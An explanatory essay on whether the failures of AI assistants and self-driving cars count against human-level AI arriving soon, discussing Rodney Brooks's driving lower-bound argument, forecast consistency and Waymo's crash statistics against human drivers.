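# Shortcomings of AI assistants and self-driving cars as evidence against human-level machines arriving soon

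## What the doubt claims, and the terms it uses

Some people cite the shortcomings of current products as a reason to doubt that machines will soon match the full range of intelligent human behaviour. Self-driving cars carry passengers in only some cities, and AI assistants that can write a fluent essay sometimes book a dinner reservation for the wrong day. They argue that if this is what years of work have produced, a machine that can do everything people do is unlikely to arrive within a few years.

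A typical case is *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* (Bouchard, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users often debate when human-level machines will arrive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a machine with human-level ability across the board. Yarrow Bouchard had a hunch that driving takes a much narrower range of abilities. Yet no company had a car that could drive wherever and whenever a typical person could, and every project kept a human in the driver's seat or on call to help remotely. Bouchard asked how likely it was that nobody would have solved driving by 2023 if AGI were to arrive by 2030 or 2035.

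Bouchard also listed six ways the hunch might be wrong. One was that driving might be close to an AGI-level problem, which Bouchard rated highly plausible. Another was that the computer that fits in a car might be too small, a limit that language models in data centres do not face. Some readers rejected the premise. One commenter on *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* replied that anyone in San Francisco, Phoenix or Wuhan already could, and that politics and regulation were holding robotaxis back elsewhere. Another pointed to the remote operators who kept stepping in to help Cruise's robotaxis. The two commenters disagreed partly about facts and partly about what "driverless" means.

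Three years on, the question needs rewording, because a driverless car is only just on sale and no car on sale can drive itself everywhere. In November 2026, Tesla opened orders for the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, reported on 3 December that it would be the first such vehicle sold to the public. But it drives only inside the zones where Tesla runs its own robotaxis, which Reuters' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab robotaxi for personal use* (2026) lists as Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami. Musk also told shareholders that Tesla had not yet finished the software that keeps an owner's car from getting stuck beyond rescue.

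### Not soon, never, and no mind

People often run three claims together in these conversations:

- **Not soon.** Machines will not behave like people across the whole range within the next ten years or so.
- **Never.** No machine could do it, however long engineers kept at it.
- **No mind.** Even a machine that did it would not think or feel anything.

The doubt about cars and assistants is that human-level machines will not arrive soon. This is a claim about engineering and dates, and someone can hold it while fully expecting success by 2080. "Never" implies "not soon", but not the reverse. A robotaxi that stalls in 2026 shows a limit of that robotaxi. Concluding "never" from it requires a further premise, that some part of human performance is beyond any possible machine. The mathematician Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that people mostly reach this premise by generalising from the machines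 they have seen.

The claim that machines could not have minds needs a different premise, about what a mind requires besides behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes weak AI, the view that machines can act intelligently, from strong AI, the further view that such action can be real intelligence. A person can accept weak AI and reject strong AI, so someone who denies that machines could have minds can without contradiction expect them to be doing every human job by 2030.

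Roman Yampolskiy (2021) also separates these positions in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where he lists "Too Far", "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious" as different reasons people give for not worrying about AI.

### Human-level behaviour and the gap

*Full-range human-level behaviour* means doing every kind of task that people use intelligence to do, at the standard of a competent adult. The standard is that of an ordinary driver or bookkeeper rather than a champion, and excelling at one kind of task does not make up for failing at another.

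Many writers call human-level machine intelligence AGI, but they define the term differently. In the comments on *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant counts GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as an AGI already, though one with no drive to act and no ability to improve itself. Other definitions cover only non-physical tasks, which excludes driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks assumes a wider definition when he remarks that a machine with human-level capabilities ought to be able to drive. People who use different definitions can therefore predict AGI decades apart while agreeing about what any given machine can do.

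*Near-term* means within about ten years of the forecast under discussion. Bouchard's two dates are seven and twelve years out, so only the first is near-term. A shortcoming in today's products weighs more against a forecast for two years' time than against one for twelve. Steven Byrnes, replying to Bouchard, illustrated how much can happen in twelve years by pointing out that neural networks were a backwater of AI research in December 2011. He added that he was arguing against confident scepticism about 2035, not for confidence that AGI would arrive by then.

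An *engineering obstacle* is a task that present methods cannot yet do well enough, as opposed to one that no machine could do. Driving in snow is an example. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's cars cope with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is still working on snowier winters. That unfinished work gives no reason to think that no machine could drive in snow.

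A *competence gap* is the measured difference in performance between a product and a competent person doing the same task under the same conditions. If a clerk and an assistant each handle the same hundred bookings, and the clerk gets 98 right and the assistant 90, the gap is eight percentage points. The assistant also makes five times as many errors. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. The conditions must match because if the clerk may phone the restaurant and the assistant may not, part of the gap is due to phone access.

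### Ability, reliability and deployment

A product has the *ability* to do a task if it can do the task at all, and it is *reliable* if it does so nearly every time. *Deployment* means that someone sells the product and people use it. People arguing about robotaxis often switch between these three ideas.

In the autumn of 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were able to carry passengers on freeways in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, but they were not yet reliable there. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited recurring incursions of this kind, including some in May,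 and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market. It said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

That last step was a change in deployment, since the cars were no worse at freeway driving the day after the ban than the day before. Meanwhile, deployment on city streets was growing. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was in 14 cities in September.

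An assistant has the ability to book a flight if it has ever found the right flight, filled in the form and paid. Its reliability is the share of attempts that come out right, which tends to fall as jobs get longer. If a booking takes twenty steps, each goes right 99 times in 100, and any slip ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only about 82 times in 100 (0.99 to the twentieth power). The assistant is deployed when a company lets customers use it with their own credit cards. Deployment is a noisy sign of either ability or reliability, because a cautious company may hold back an assistant that works and a hasty one may release an assistant that doesn't.

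Reliability is also the hardest of these to judge from outside. The widely shared video of the patrol incident proves that the failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires records of the uneventful trips. Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ties reliability to audit trails, accepted benchmark tests and the review of near misses, with aviation's flight recorders as his model.

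### The driving levels

Engineers grade driving systems on a scale from SAE International, a professional association for the vehicle industries. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts these systems by what the human and the system are each supposed to do. Driving here means the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what turns up, but not choosing the destination.

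| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who copes if it fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, supervising a system that handles both | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within its operating limits | The person, when asked to take over |
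| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within its operating limits | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The large break comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a person is still the driver even with their feet off the pedals and while not steering, according to SAE's chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). At Level 4, the car must get itself to safety when something fails. The 2016 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* gives the example of a car in a city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

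*Operating limits*, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, roads, weather and speeds that a system's makers designed it for, whether or not a regulator lets it drive there. Level 4 differs from Level 5 only in having these limits, which can be wide or narrow. A shuttle that circles one corporate campus and a robotaxi fleet that covers a dozen cities are both Level 4.

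SAE assigns levels by the role the design gives each party, not by how well the system performs, so a Level 4 car may be safer than a human driver or much more dangerous. Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes human control and automation look like a trade-off, when good design can offer plenty of both. For judging the doubt, the lack of a reliability measure is the bigger problem, because people can mistake "Level 4" for a test result.

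*Remote assistance* is the term that causes the most confusion. It means that when a driverless car meets a situation it cannot make sense of, a person elsewhere gives it information or advice, and the car then proceeds on its own (AutoVision News, *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*). If that person takes the controls, it is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automated driving, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). A car that only asks for advice therefore keeps its Level 4 label. Bouchard was still right to mention the helpers, because a comparison with unaided human drivers has to allow for any part of the car's performance that comes from a person.

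### Three generations of assistant

An *assistant* is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. The word covers three rather different designs.

The command-driven assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, turned speech into text and matched the text to a list of commands that developers had prepared. They then picked out details such as a time or a song title and ran the routine for that command. They could handle "Wake me at seven" but probably not "Wake me in time for my usual train", because nobody had written that command.

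Chat assistants, which became a mass product with OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, have no such list and will attempt nearly any request, so the typical failure changed from an apology to a confident wrong answer. They run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions. In their basic form, chat assistants only produce words, and the user takes any action.

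An *agent* is an assistant that carries out many steps on its own. The model proposes a step, other software performs it in a browser or a booking system, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or has gone wrong. This design comes closest to a human assistant, but a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long job.

A complaint about an assistant therefore needs a date. Siri's blunders in 2015 were good evidence about assistants built on fixed lists of commands, but they are poor evidence about language models, which work and fail differently.

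### Three hard cases

A car that drives flawlessly in Phoenix and nowhere else is able and reliable within its limits, where the competence gap is zero or even in the car's favour. It is still a Level 4 car and falls short of human-level driving, because an adult who learned to drive in Phoenix can fly to Denver and rent a car the same afternoon. How much this shortfall should worry a forecaster depends on its cause. The limit is one of deployment if the company only lacks a permit for Denver, and one of ability if the software would fail on Denver's roads. Chris Leong, another commenter on Bouchard's post, described adapting the technology city by city as costly. Waymo has since repeated the process often enough to reach 14 cities, but a person who learned to drive in Phoenix needs nothing like it to drive elsewhere.

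An assistant that proves theorems but mishandles a booking beats nearly every adult at one task and still lacks full-range human-level behaviour. Similarly, MYCIN, an early medical program, approached expert skill at diagnosing blood infections but could do nothing else. The failed booking matters even though the proofs are real achievements, but what it shows depends on its cause. The assistant may be unable to make bookings at all, it may fail one time in ten, or its owner may never have given it access to the calendar, in which case the error shows little about its competence. People double-book too, so the assistant's error rate should be compared with a human assistant's, not with perfection.

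A mouse can't drive or prove theorems, but most people think it has a mind because it sees, fears the cat and feels pain. So failure at human tasks cannot by itself show that something has no mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing offered success as grounds for crediting a machine with human-level intelligence, but he did not offer failure as proof that it has none. Anyone who reads the test that way has to deny intelligence to every animal as well. Likewise, a robotaxi getting lost among traffic cones is no evidence for or against machine minds. Whether a machine that could drive, make bookings and prove theorems as people do would have a mind is a separate question that needs its own argument.

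## The argument that driving sets a lower bound

In May 2019, the website The Ringer reported that car executives were backing away from their promises of driverless cars. Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), took this retreat as the starting point for an argument about something much larger than cars. It has four steps:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
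2. Driving is only a part of what such a machine could do.
3. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, puts driverless cars 30 to 50 years off.
4. So human-level machines are at least 30 to 50 years off too.

Urmson was a shrewd person to cite because he had little reason to exaggerate how hard self-driving was. He had helped a university team win a 2007 US government contest for driverless vehicles, according to a profile by the sensor maker Velodyne Lidar, and by 2019 he was running Aurora, a self-driving company. He had once hoped that his son would never need a driving licence.

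Many readers answered that cities could make driving easier for machines by putting beacons in the road or letting cars talk to each other. Brooks agreed that this would probably happen, but explained in the comments that his argument was that "A is strictly a superset of B", where A is the full set of human abilities and B is driving. If B will take 30 to 50 years, A will take at least as long. The readers were proposing to replace B with a different task, C, and how soon C arrives has no bearing on A. So "driving" in this argument has to mean driving on roads as they are, among human drivers.

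Counting from 2019, Urmson's figure gives a range of 2049 to 2069. Brooks set it against several forecasts of human-level AI:

| Forecast | Date given | Against 2049–2069 |
|---|---|---|
| 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference | 2023 to 2028 | At least 21 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 2029 | 20 years too early |
| Future of Life Institute survey | About 2050 | At the start of the range |
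| Average of 18 people in a book by Martin Ford | About 2099 | 30 years after the range |

The last row doesn't fit Brooks's conclusion that Ford's experts are on average wildly optimistic, because their average date of 2099 is thirty years later than the bound of 2069. (Brooks was one of the 18 experts, and his answer of 2200 raised the average, but without him it is still about 2093.) A lower bound alone can only rule out dates that are too early, so to call the experts optimistic he also needs the premise, which he mentions in passing, that driving is a *very* low bound and general intelligence will come long after it.

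### The inequality

The sound part of the argument needs no date from Urmson or anyone else. Let A now stand for the event that a human-level machine exists by some year, and B for the event that some machine can drive at human level by that year. If every human-level machine can drive, then A never happens without B, and

P(A) ≤ P(B)

This holds because B can happen with or without A, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of B without A, which can't be negative. The same is true for every year, so a forecaster's date for even odds of human-level machines can't be earlier than her date for even odds of human-level driving.

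Suppose a forecaster gives human-level machines a 40% chance by 2036 and human-level driving a 20% chance, but agrees that a human-level machine could drive. Her forecasts are inconsistent, and a friend could make money from her through two trades at prices that are fair by her own numbers. The friend sells her a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if human-level machines exist by 2036, and buys a ticket from her for 20 cents that pays a dollar if human-level driving exists by then.

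- If neither arrives, she has lost 20 cents.
- If both arrive, the two dollars cancel out and she has still lost 20 cents.
- If only driving arrives, she has lost $1.20.

She comes out ahead only if there is a human-level machine that can't drive, and she has already agreed that this can't happen.

She has to cut the 40% to 20%, raise the 20% to 40%, or move both to somewhere in between, such as 30%. Which change is right depends on where the numbers came from. If she has spent ten years writing software for cars and took the 40% from a magazine, she should probably lower the 40%. But if she reached the 20% by asking only whether today's car companies will finish the job with today's methods, she left out one way driving could be solved, and the 20% is too low. Brooks's essay treats lowering the 40% as the only option.

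Groups of forecasters contradict themselves in the same way. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 or 2116* discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so at least one of those dates is wrong, though again the contradiction doesn't show which.

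Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who lost bets on self-driving cars, writes in *Self driving car bets* that the slow progress of cars had tempered his AI timelines, but not enough to bring his probability of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years below 30%. He also noticed that people working on cars had tended to think 30% by July 2023 was too high for self-driving, while the AGI researchers he most respected tended to think 30% by July 2033 was too low for AGI.

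### What Urmson was forecasting

Brooks can get from the inequality to "not before 2049" only if Urmson's estimate is about the ability to drive. In the sentence Brooks quotes, driverless cars join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", which could just as well describe how long it takes to replace a country's cars.

One commenter on Brooks's post collected other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and said the technology would take 30 to 50 years to spread. In one, he spoke of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. In another, from 2018, he said that Aurora's partners would like to see deployment in 2020 or 2021. The commenter concluded that Urmson's date for having the technology ready was close to Elon Musk's, who was promising a million self-driving Teslas by 2020.

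Brooks replied that the commenter was "mining words to find a story that is not in them". He wrote that Urmson clearly thought Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and that the early deployments would be in limited areas, usually ones where a confused car could just stop, and would not be one-for-one replacements for cars with drivers. He also rejected the idea that the number of cars without safety drivers would go from zero to tens of thousands by 2021. The commenter then claimed more narrowly that Urmson was forecasting Level 4 taxis, and argued that these would be a huge milestone in themselves.

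The commenter describes Urmson's predictions more accurately than Brooks does. When Velodyne Lidar asked Urmson where and when widespread deployment would come first, he predicted small-scale deployments within five years, then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. He gave the same two figures in an April 2019 interview, The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, where he treated Levels 4 and 5 together as the point at which a passenger can sleep in the car. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reproduces parts of a Slate interview in which he expected robot cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years and "everywhere" in 30 to 50 years. He described the first phase as the one that proves "that the technology actually works". He doesn't give a separate date for Level 5 in any of these interviews, so Brooks seems to have supplied that himself.

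But the commenter was wrong to group Urmson with Musk. Musk was promising cars that nobody would need to watch, which The Ringer took to mean Level 5, while Urmson attributed the 2020 date to his partners. The modest part of Urmson's forecast held up well. By December 2023, a reader could tell Bouchard to hail a robotaxi in San Francisco or Phoenix.

The inequality concerns when a machine will be able to drive, not when self-driving cars will be widely used. If a human-level machine appeared tomorrow, some machine would be able to drive, but nearly every car on the road would still have a person at the wheel. Factories would have to build the new vehicles, regulators approve them, and owners give up their old cars. A forecast that this transition will take until 2060 is compatible with human-level machines arriving in 2035.

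Brooks himself has since drawn a very similar distinction. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he complained that people confuse the time it takes to get a research idea working with the time it takes to deploy a product at scale. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway. He rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, and in 2026 he took a Waymo in San Francisco, where the company then had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles. The Waymo dropped him off somewhere other than his house. He thinks that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first. If he is right, a date for driverless cars "everywhere" is a poor proxy for the date when a machine can first drive as people do.

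Brooks could instead compare deployment with deployment, and argue that widespread human-level machines can't come before widespread driverless cars. This version is weaker, because the superset relation no longer holds. A general machine could be in use in every office while most people still drove their old cars. Brooks notes that copying software costs almost nothing, although he adds that businesses still tend to take 20 years or more to adopt it.

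Some of Urmson's 30 to 50 years must be for technical work, since "everywhere" includes snow and mountain roads that the first few cities may not have. He doesn't say in the interviews how much. His words are about as consistent with cars first being able to drive anywhere in the 2030s as in the 2060s.

The lower bound also depends on which expert's forecast is used. Quartz's *Timeline past present and future of self driving cars* quotes the roboticist Henrik Christensen, who predicted in 2017 that driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away, which means between 2027 and 2032. That would leave room for Kurzweil's date of 2029. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said the same year that nobody in the industry was even close to Level 5, but he gave no date that could serve as a bound. Bob Blum, a computer scientist who commented on Brooks's post and fully accepted its logic, expected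 Level 5 by about 2040. With his date, the argument rules out human-level machines before 2040, nine years before Brooks's range begins.

### A machine without a car

The first step, that a human-level machine could drive, is less obvious for a program that runs in a data centre. One of Brooks's readers asked whether an AGI could drive, since driving seemed to be a reflexive skill with little connection to reasoning. Brooks answered that if it can't do things people can be taught to do, it isn't as general as a person and so isn't AGI.

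That follows if AGI means full-range human-level behaviour. But some definitions leave out physical tasks, and a forecaster who uses one of them can consistently expect AGI in 2030 and human-level driving in 2050. Brooks's argument doesn't apply to her forecast.

An adult who has sold her car can still drive, so the fair test of a machine is whether it could drive if someone connected it to a suitable car. For most physical work, the equivalent condition is hard to meet, since even a program that knew everything about plumbing would need hands to do the job. Christiano assumed, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that human-level AGI would need cheap human-like bodies before it could do human-level physical labour.

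Driving requires much less, because the car serves as the machine's body. Engineers have already built cars with cameras, other sensors, and computer-controlled steering and brakes, so a machine that understood the road as people do would need little new hardware. Driving therefore suits Brooks's argument better than a task like plumbing, where a critic could blame the robot's hands for its failure.

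Bouchard's point about the size of a car's computer remains a worry. A general machine that filled a data centre would have to steer over a radio link, with delays and dead spots. Those problems might make it impractical for driving cars for years, even if it had the ability. The bound therefore applies to a machine that can drive on hardware of whatever size it needs, which could come well before a driverless car that anyone would want to buy.

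### If both abilities arrive together

Even if Urmson meant ability and was right about his industry, and even if everyone agrees that a human-level machine must be able to drive, Brooks's conclusion doesn't follow, because a general machine could learn to drive. People learn in a few months of lessons, and by Brooks's own account a machine that couldn't be taught to drive wouldn't be general. If a general machine appeared in 2035, human-level driving would appear that year or very soon after, whatever the car companies had achieved by then.

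A forecast of 30 to 50 years for driving therefore assumes that no general machine comes first. Urmson was talking about his own industry's work, and nothing in the interviews suggests that he had considered what would happen if someone else built a machine able to learn any human job. Brooks treats Urmson's estimate as unconditional, and so assumes much of what he wants to prove.

The forecaster's numbers show the difference. Suppose her 20% was the chance that engineers solve driving by 2036 in a world without general machines. To get her overall chance for driving, she has to add in the worlds where a general machine exists and can drive:

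P(B) = P(A) + 0.2 × (1 − P(A))

With P(A) at 40%, this gives 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%. Her forecasts were consistent all along, and she had only mislabelled one of them. The result is similar whatever she thinks about general machines:

| Chance of a human-level machine by 2036 | Chance of human-level driving by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 70% | 76% |

The right-hand number is higher in every row, so her estimates satisfy the inequality. Even if she thought the car companies had no chance without a general machine, the two columns would be equal, which the inequality allows. Pessimism about the industry's present approach therefore doesn't limit the chance of a human-level machine.

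There could plausibly be two routes to the same skill. According to one commenter on *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks today's AI could produce self-driving cars, but only with immense amounts of engineering, such as hand-written behaviour for unusual situations. A company on that route could need decades, and a general learner might overtake it. The post's title can be read as consistent with the inequality, despite seeming to contradict it, because the quickest way to make a car that drives anywhere might be to build the general machine first.

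Brooks could reply that this order of events is unlikely. Driving should be solved well before general intelligence, because it is the easier problem and easier problems are usually solved first. He needed this premise earlier against Ford's experts, and it is a much stronger claim than the inequality. If driving had to be solved at least ten years before human-level machines arrived, the absence of a Level 5 car at the end of 2026 would rule out human-level machines until the end of 2036.

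But the superset relation implies only that self-driving can't come later than human-level machines, not that it comes ten years earlier. Any estimate of the gap has to rest on evidence about which tasks are hard for machines, and machines often struggle with things that people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. One reader told Brooks that fully autonomous cars would need something close to complete AGI, in which case the two would arrive almost together. Brooks wasn't sure that Level 5 needed full AGI, but acknowledged that he might be too optimistic.

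His scepticism about forecasting also makes the general route harder to dismiss, because if nobody can predict when research breakthroughs will come, we can't be confident that the one that matters won't come before 2049. He told one reader that he had started using the year 2300 for AGI to illustrate the "absolute inanity" of predicting when people will understand intelligence. He told another that guessing which research ideas will succeed is a losing strategy, and that it took 30 years to get from back propagation, a method of training neural networks, to deep learning.

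Brooks's argument can still help people check whether their forecasts are consistent. Anyone who gives full-range human-level machines a 40% chance by 2036 has to give at least a 40% chance to a machine that can drive through an unfamiliar city in bad weather, on existing roads and without remote human help. Some people will find that they don't believe the second claim. They were picturing a very good office worker when they gave the first number, and they should either lower it or say they meant office work. Others will believe the second claim because they expect a general learner to pick up driving too, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

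The same check works for any other human task. A machine that can do the full range of human tasks can't be more likely than one that can do plumbing or nursing, so the tightest limit on its probability comes from the task a forecaster thinks machines are least likely to manage. If driving were solved next year, that limit might not change.

The argument is strongest against the claim that human-level machines are already here. That claim isn't a forecast, so it doesn't matter which ability comes first or what Urmson meant. If a company says it has a machine that can do everything people do, it should be able to connect the machine to a car and teach it to drive.

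## How self-driving cars compare with human drivers

On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers. But they can't go to many places where ordinary drivers routinely go, and in California they stop for help from a person about once every 200 miles. People who cite self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that human-level machines will arrive soon usually assume that the cars drive worse than people do. Whether they do depends on whether the comparison is about crashes, range of conditions or independence, and a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on another.

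All of these are fairer tests than the industry's old promises. Elon Musk predicted in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and he also promised a million self-driving Teslas by 2020. Neither happened. These failures are a reason to distrust Musk's dates, but they don't show what cars can do in 2026.

### Crashes on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

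| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. The injury figure is more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and the same calculation gives a range of 79% to 85%. Both ranges account for chance variation in the fleet's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

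Waymo takes the human crash rate from police reports. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo chose them, and both make the cars it sells rides in look safer by comparison.

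Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the result independently with a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while people tend to call the police only after a real collision. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and its competitors, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

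That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. This is a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction is 81%, almost identical to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

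The injury results match closely, but the estimates of how often human drivers crash differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area, used different years, and didn't adjust for unreported crashes. Compared with their lower human rate, Waymo's cars still had about 76% fewer injury crashes. The advantage is large by either method, but its size is too uncertain to state to the nearest percentage point.

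The check also wasn't fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues used crash descriptions that the companies wrote and mileage that Waymo supplied. To test whether their judgments favored Waymo, they checked how often the reports mentioned police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and in 16% of those they hadn't. They concluded that they had, if anything, counted too many of Waymo's crashes.

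### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The two sources sort crashes somewhat differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Type of crash | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024, from Teoh and colleagues (95% interval) | Injury crashes to June 2026, from Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 85% fewer (60% to 94% fewer) | 97% fewer |
| Sideways contact | 77% fewer (55% to 88% fewer) | 82% fewer |
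| Rear-end | 70% fewer (53% to 81% fewer) | 48% fewer |
| Crossing or turning | 61% fewer (41% to 74% fewer) | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) | 86% fewer |

The 19% in the cyclist row is less alarming than it looks because it comes from only three crashes. Waymo's longer record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

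Waymo's own figures show the least improvement over human drivers in rear-end crashes, mostly because other drivers hit its cars from behind. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all the companies that file reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two happen equally often.

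Jang considers whether robotaxis cause some of these crashes by braking too abruptly, which would make the cars look less likely to hit others than they are. He looked at how often the driverless cars were already stationary when they were hit from behind, and found nothing to suggest the problem. Waymo's figures include these crashes, so any that its cars cause already make its results worse.

### What the comparison leaves out

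Jang also measured the effect of empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. Among the more serious crashes in his data, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often these crashes hurt someone. They can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

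The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or racing, as Teoh and colleagues point out. A competent adult does better than average, but to match Waymo would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Nobody knows exactly how competent adults compare, because there are no good records of how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Having newer cars doesn't seem to explain much of Waymo's advantage. Waymo cites an insurance study, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years and 92% fewer than those of all ages.

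Both comparisons exclude freeways and include little driving in snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car helped cause them, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi cuts across a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo's total doesn't include that crash.

Comparing crash rates carelessly can also make self-driving cars look worse than human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This rate can't be compared directly with the human rate of 4.06, because it includes any contact, however slight, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports to NHTSA, the impact changed the vehicles'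 speed by less than one mile per hour.

### Whether the miles are enough to judge deaths

Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't list fatal crashes separately. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over the 50 million Waymo miles in the study. Waymo's cars had none, but human drivers would have had a one in three chance of also having none.

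Over 271.3 million miles, an average driver would have had about six fatal crashes. Whether Waymo has clearly done better depends on how many of its three or so serious crashes were fatal. If none were, the evidence would be quite strong, because an average driver would get that far without a fatal crash only about once in 400 attempts. If two were, an average driver would have about a one in 16 chance of doing at least as well, which statisticians usually don't accept as proof. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category when it can't get the police report, so the count of three could be low.

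Even a record with no deaths so far would be enough to show only a large advantage over human drivers in avoiding fatal crashes. Showing that the cars have 20% fewer fatal crashes would take roughly 4 billion miles. Waymo's cars plausibly save lives on city streets, and the fall in serious injuries supports this, but the data on fatal crashes alone isn't yet enough to confirm it.

### Where the cars can go

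Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), and in 13 according to a CNN report from the same week, which Scripps News carried as *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The areas include San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver. In late 2026, Waymo provided over 500,000 paid rides a week. California's share was about 357,000 in September, according to Hubbard's figures.

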